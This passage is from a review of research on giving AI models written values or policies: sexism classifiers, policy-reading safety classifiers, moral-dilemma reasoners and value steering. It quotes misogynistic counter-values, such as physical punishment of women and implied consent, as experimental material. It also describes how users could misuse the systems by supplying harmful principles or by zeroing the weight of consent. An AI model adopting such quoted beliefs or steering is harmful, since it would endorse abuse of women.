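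Bang and colleagues also report that one baseline, a RoBERTa model trained on reworded texts, fell by 43.18 points. This can't be right, because the model ended at 30.64 and no baseline had started above 58.80. The figure matches VA-RoBERTa's original score minus the baseline's new one. The baseline fell by at most 28.16 points, compared with 17.22 for VA-RoBERTa. Bang and colleagues describe weak generalisation as expected and leave it to future work.

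### Classifiers that read a whole policy

Direct prompting did badly in 2022, but companies have since trained large models specifically to be prompted this way. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) presents two downloadable models that take a written policy along with the text, reason about it and assign a label.

In OpenAI's internal test, the models read several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the same model before the special training and 43.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better. The new models are also too slow and expensive to run on everything users post, so OpenAI first uses smaller classifiers in its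 own moderation to pick out what needs a closer look. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends the models to developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier, or who care more about explainable labels than speed.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test on 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty, and a model had to list exactly which rules the conversation broke. The easiest policy contains separate rules, and the second adds exceptions and conditions. For the hardest, the researchers rewrote the rules in the vocabulary of an invented framework so that a model could not rely on what it already knew about safety. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which a model found exactly the right set of rules.

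| Model and procedure | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Much of the OpenAI model's difficulty came from applying a long policy all at once. When it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out, it handled exceptions almost as well as separate rules. It still did badly on the invented frameworks.

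The lowest numbers partly reflect how strict the measure is. Policies at the hardest level have 33 rules on average, and other language models set the correct answers by majority vote. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the sample they checked. If 5% of the rule labels were wrong, and the errors were independent, a model that judged every rule correctly would still match all 33 labels in only about 18% of cases. A less strict measure is the share of disagreements among the rules that either the model or the answer key marks as broken. Judging one rule at a time, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b disagreed on 13.6% at the easiest level and 32.0% at the hardest, and GPT-5.5 on 13.1% and 27.1%. So unfamiliar standards do seem harder, as they were for Bang's classifiers.

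Zhang and colleagues also found that models often fail on the simple rules because they match keywords. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the chatbot as endorsing a claim it had only quoted or denied.

### Labels from people who hold the values

Bang's test labels show how a text should be classified under a value if the rule is right, but not what people who hold that value would think of it. Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2026), in *The Relevance of Value Systems for Offensive Language Detection*, asked such people directly. They wrote 2,532 neutrally worded sentences about controversial topics, such as "(S)he lets other people consume pornography." American Christians, conservatives, liberals and ecologically conscious people then imagined overhearing each sentence said about a like-minded friend and said whether it was offensive. In total, 1,339 sentences were offensive to at least one group,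 but only 152 were offensive to all four.

The researchers then asked language models to predict each group's verdict and, for comparison, what the average person would find offensive. Naming the group raised GPT-5's F1 from 68.5 to 75.0, while a single member of the group, judged against the majority of five, scored 81.2. Comparing the two prompts shows how much the stated value improves on predictions from the text alone, which Bang's experiments do not measure. GPT-5 was the only one of five models that improved for all four groups, and Llama 4 did slightly worse on average when the prompt named the group.

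But Wiegand and colleagues gave the models the name of a group, whereas Bang's team gave them a stated belief. A model given a group name has to infer what conservatives or Christians believe, and it may rely on a stereotype. A user can't correct that stereotype by editing a one-word label, but can make a written value as specific as they like.

### Learning values from disagreement

*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) trains a classifier on groups of labels instead of giving it written values. It starts from datasets whose labels reflect conflicting views, often of the same text, and groups the labels by the reasons given for them, by an existing list of human values, or by annotators' characteristics such as age and ethnicity. The model represents a text as a list of numbers, e(x), learns another list, v, for each group, and predicts the label from their sum, e(x) + v.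 An extra term in training pushes the model's average predictions for each group towards that group's actual labels.

Parappan and Henao measured performance by AUC, which for two labels is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. On 990 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 60 people, the model scored 0.75. An otherwise similar model that ignored the groups scored 0.68, and one trained only on majority labels scored 0.66. On a second dataset, of social media posts from eight world regions, the gain was only from 0.61 to 0.63, and the model became worse at predicting minority opinions. They attribute these weaker results to having only the gender, age and region of those annotators. A group such as "Asian" can combine several cultures whose members disagree with one another.

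The results for groups based on reasons need more caution. On one set of moral judgements, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.76, but at test time the model's group came from the reason attached to the label it had to predict. The comparison model had no such hint. GPT-4 also generated the labels and reasons in that dataset, so they are not direct evidence of how people disagree.

When people supply the labels, as they did for the chatbot conversations and the social media posts, learning from disagreement avoids Bang's problem of labels set by rule. However, it turns the value into a list of numbers that nobody can read or rewrite. Someone whose belief matches none of the groups can't type it in, and adding it would take new annotations and more training.

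## Who should choose the values, and what if they are harmful?

Bang's teams stated values in plain words so that people other than engineers could write them. In the ethics statement of the classifier paper, Bang and colleagues propose that society, ethicists and social scientists define the values together, and that engineers build only the mechanism that applies them rather than defining values "directly in the training data or in the code itself".

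With AiSocrates, Bang and colleagues similarly wanted an "AI interlocutor" that people could use to think through a moral problem, based on principles a person had chosen.

### The case for separating values from engineering

One model can serve groups that disagree about what counts as sexism if the definition is part of the input. Bang and colleagues call this inclusivity. They also expect definitions to keep changing, as the meaning of sexism has.

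They also argue that a written value makes a judgement easier to explain. Someone who disagrees with a label can see whether they object to the standard or to how the classifier applied it. But the value explains the label only if the classifier used it, and a classifier could do fairly well on the team's main test by memorising which statements were counter-values.

The AiSocrates team's main argument for having a person choose the principles is human control. They call this a safety measure because it ensures that somebody is accountable for what the machine writes.

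The classifier paper is less clear about who should choose the values. Its ethics statement leaves the choice to society and experts, but its task description leaves it to a user of the system or to existing moral philosophy. A user could enter a value that society's representatives have rejected, and the paper has no procedure for settling that conflict.

### Engineers wrote the values anyway

In the experiments, the engineers did define the values. They took the categories of sexism from an existing dataset but wrote the values and counter-values themselves.

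Some of the value statements are questionably worded. On stereotypes about people's attributes, the value is that differences in people's qualities and tastes are not based on gender, and the counter-value is that women and men behave differently "because they have been raised and educated differently". A feminist who blames upbringing for such differences could accept both statements, yet the labelling rule treats them as opposites. The counter-value for the pay gap, that women earn less because they contribute less at work, is a claim about causes, not a standard of behaviour. The counter-value for motherhood combines the harmless idea that motherhood is honourable with the demand that a woman should be a mother.

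A social scientist might have caught these problems, which supports the team's proposal. But somebody still has to put a society's views into sentences, and small differences in wording can change which label is correct.

### Policies in the prompt and values in the model

In *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that developers should train general-purpose language models to reason well about ethics and leave most values to the people who build or use each application. A model that ended every rude conversation, for example, would be useless in customer service, where many users are frustrated.

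Their prompt combines a task, a dilemma x and a policy π that ranks moral principles. An answer y is ethically consistent if it is a valid resolution of the dilemma under the policy, which they write as

x ∧ π ⊢ₑ y.

If the policy is too vague to settle the dilemma, the model should reply that it can't decide.

In one dilemma, Monica has done most of the work on a research paper, and her friend Aisha wants to be first author to improve her chances of getting a PhD place. The most abstract policy puts loyalty above impartiality. A more specific one puts loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality, and the most specific one mentions Aisha and the norms of scientific publishing.

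Rao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models on four dilemmas, with 18 policies for each. GPT-4 gave the answer the researchers expected 93% of the time, while GPT-3 did so 53% of the time, about the level of guessing. The best of five human annotators agreed with the researchers on only 51 of the 72 cases, or 71%. Some policies may therefore have been ambiguous, which makes it hard to accept the team's description of GPT-4 as a "nearly perfect ethical reasoner". The expected answer was never "can't decide", so the experiment didn't test whether a model would give that answer when a policy doesn't settle the dilemma.

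Without any policy, GPT-4 also had leanings of its own, favouring individualism and professional ethics over personal, social and cultural ties. In one dilemma, Rajesh, who is not a vegetarian, must either deceive his neighbours in an Indian village to get a home near work or live farther away out of respect for their beliefs. Even when given a policy that put compassion for those beliefs first, GPT-4 advised taking the nearby home, on the grounds that Rajesh could keep his diet and respect the neighbours too.

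ChatGPT followed the policies 68% of the time, compared with 83% for text-davinci-003, an older model with less training on human feedback. Rao's team suspect that heavy alignment training makes models rigid. But GPT-4 did best, and OpenAI trained it on human feedback too, so such training can't be the whole explanation.

Bang and colleagues concede that a completely unfiltered model could spread harm. They accept building in a small set of broad, widely shared values, though someone would still have to choose those values.

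### Working with many values at once

Asking people to state the relevant values assumes that they can think of them. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 list values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations that people had typed into the Delphi demo, then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on the 218,000 results. In their example of a lie that protects a friend's feelings, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in its favour.

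Kaleido can also combine the values v that bear on an action a into an overall verdict:

V(a) = Σ R(v | a) × V(v | a)

R(v | a) is how relevant the value v is to the action a, and V(v | a) is how far v supports or opposes a. Users can see what each value contributes and set its weight to zero to exclude it.

In this case GPT-4 proposed the values. All three annotators approved 91% of the items they checked. When the researchers asked for missing values, people suggested something only 0.35% of the time. That is a weak test of completeness, since people who have just read a plausible list may not think hard about what it omits. Another study of 613 people found no significant differences between social groups in how they judged the values, but all the participants were based in the United States. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

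In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt can also control how strongly a model expresses a value. They told ten models to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects each of 32 values, rights and duties. Another language model ranked the answers against reference texts to place them on a scale from −10 to 10.

Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 shifted their level of benevolence the most in both directions, whereas Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed close to their usual level even when told to reject benevolence strongly. Gemma 3 also judged the texts, so its way of ranking them may have influenced the comparison.

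When Kim's team set five values at once, the one with the highest target dominated. Someone who carefully lists several values may therefore get an answer that mostly reflects the one with the highest target. The models usually toned down the values they were supposed to reject but did not reverse them.

Stated values did help in a more practical test. Kim and colleagues used 5% of a survey dataset to estimate the values of 22 demographic groups, then had three models predict each group's most common answers. Adding these value profiles raised average accuracy by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points over a prompt that only named the group. Some of this gain is unsurprising because the profiles contained information from the groups' own answers.

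### When the stated value is a bad one

A system that follows any stated value will also follow a harmful one. The counter-values in the classifier paper include the claims that women "need to be physically punished for certain misbehavior, such as adultery" and that a woman's clothes or past behaviour can imply consent to sexual contact. Under the team's labelling rule, "non-sexist" is the correct label for a text about physical violence when the statement about punishment accompanies it.

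Bang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the values they included conflict with contemporary society, and they write that they are not suggesting tolerance of sexist behaviour or beliefs. They included these values because views of sexism differ across cultures and religions.

This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, since testing whether a classifier responds to different values requires some values that not everyone shares. It doesn't justify every use of the classifier, though. The label "non-sexist" means "not sexist according to someone who believes this". A researcher sees the belief next to the label, but website users shown only the label would take it as a plain statement about the text. Presenting such beliefs as differences between cultures also leaves out the people within each culture who reject them.

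Bang and colleagues make a similar concession about AiSocrates. They assumed that the principles would lead to harmless advice, and the person who chooses those principles is meant to be the safeguard. But they warn that someone could deliberately supply a harmful principle and get a harmful answer, and they call for a thorough review before anyone deploys the system.

The main AiSocrates experiment also ran without this safeguard, because software chose every principle. The team say they wanted to find the upper limit of the model's ability. But automatic selection may not reach that limit, since the May version sometimes paired near-identical principles, which a person could easily have avoided. People chose the principles only in the case study of five dilemmas, which did not test whether their choices made the answers safer.

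Later systems have the same weakness. In one of Sorensen and colleagues' examples, Leticia kisses Marco without his consent, and Kaleido counts consent as a reason against it. A user who set the weight of consent to zero would remove that objection from the total. Sorensen and colleagues list speech policing as a possible misuse, and they share their data only on request, for research. Kim and colleagues warn that people could use steering to amplify harmful ideologies.

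A model that resists instructions to reject benevolence is harder to misuse in this way. But its developers have decided which values users can't override, and Bang's classifier team wanted to take that decision away from engineers.

### Who is responsible for an answer?

In the May version of the AiSocrates paper, Bang and colleagues hold the person who supplies a principle responsible for any unsafe output. They reason that if a machine answers moral questions with no person involved, it is unclear who is accountable.

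However, the person who chooses the principle controls only part of the answer. One of the model's answers about the hospital administrator's early vaccine contained the false claim that hospitals were "ramping up production of the vaccine". Its answer to a question about compulsory Covid-19 vaccination covered the risk of the flu vaccine. Neither error came from the principle, so a better principle would not have prevented it. The team warns that wrong medical or legal advice is unacceptable because it could damage people's health or lead them to break the law.

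In the revised paper, Bang and colleagues hold users responsible for what they do with the output, though perhaps not for the output itself. This is fairer, because users can decide whether to act on an argument but can't fully control what the model writes. But it doesn't settle who is responsible for the text. The company that trained the language model, the developers of AiSocrates and any organisation that offered it to the public all had some control over it. Rao and colleagues make application developers responsible for supplying a policy, but they also leave a question unanswered, which is who is to blame if the model doesn't follow that policy.

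### Do people reflect or defer?

Making users responsible for their decisions assumes that they think about an answer before acting on it. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether giving reasons makes people more likely to follow moral advice. Their participants considered a version of the trolley problem in which someone can save five people by pushing a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path.

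Each participant first read advice for or against pushing the stranger, with or without an argument. ChatGPT wrote all of the advice in December 2022, but the researchers attributed some of it to a moral advisor and the rest to ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of participants who then thought it was right to push.

| Stated source and form of advice | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
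| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77 | 23 |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75 | 18 |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78 | 19 |

People's judgements depended heavily on which advice they had read, but adding an argument to the advice made no significant difference to those judgements. Participants did find advice more plausible when it came with an argument. For ChatGPT, the average rating was 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without, on a scale from 0 to 6. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people accept almost any advice to escape an uncomfortable dilemma and justify it to themselves afterwards.

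The results are evidence against the hope that a machine's arguments will make people think. But each participant saw only one side, whereas AiSocrates is meant to present opposing answers. Seeing both sides would remove the easy escape that Krügel's team describe. People might then think harder, or they might just choose the answer they already liked.

The experiment may also exaggerate how much advice influences people in general. The researchers chose this dilemma because an earlier study had found that advice had a surprisingly strong effect on people's answers to it. They had no group without advice, so they couldn't measure how much the advice changed people's views. They also analysed only the 1,269 people who later correctly identified both the advice and its source.

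### Bang's later work on measuring values

After 2022, Bang turned from supplying values to models towards measuring the values they already express. In a 2024 paper listed on the ACL Anthology's page *Yejin Bang*, Bang and three co-authors measured political bias in 11 open models on issues such as reproductive rights and climate change. They examined both what the models wrote and how loaded the language was. In 2025 Samuel Cahyawijaya, Bang and six others presented UniVaR, which represents the values in a model's answers as lists of numbers. They used it to compare how models prioritise values in 25 languages and cultures. Kim and colleagues later compared their own representation with UniVaR. Theirs was better at placing related values close together, as they had trained it to be.

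Bang's doctoral thesis at HKUST, *Can I trust AI?* (2025), treats alignment with human values as one part of trust in language models, along with reliability across many kinds of request and avoiding made-up content. Bang argues that existing benchmarks reveal little about how models represent or express values, and the thesis includes new benchmarks for both.
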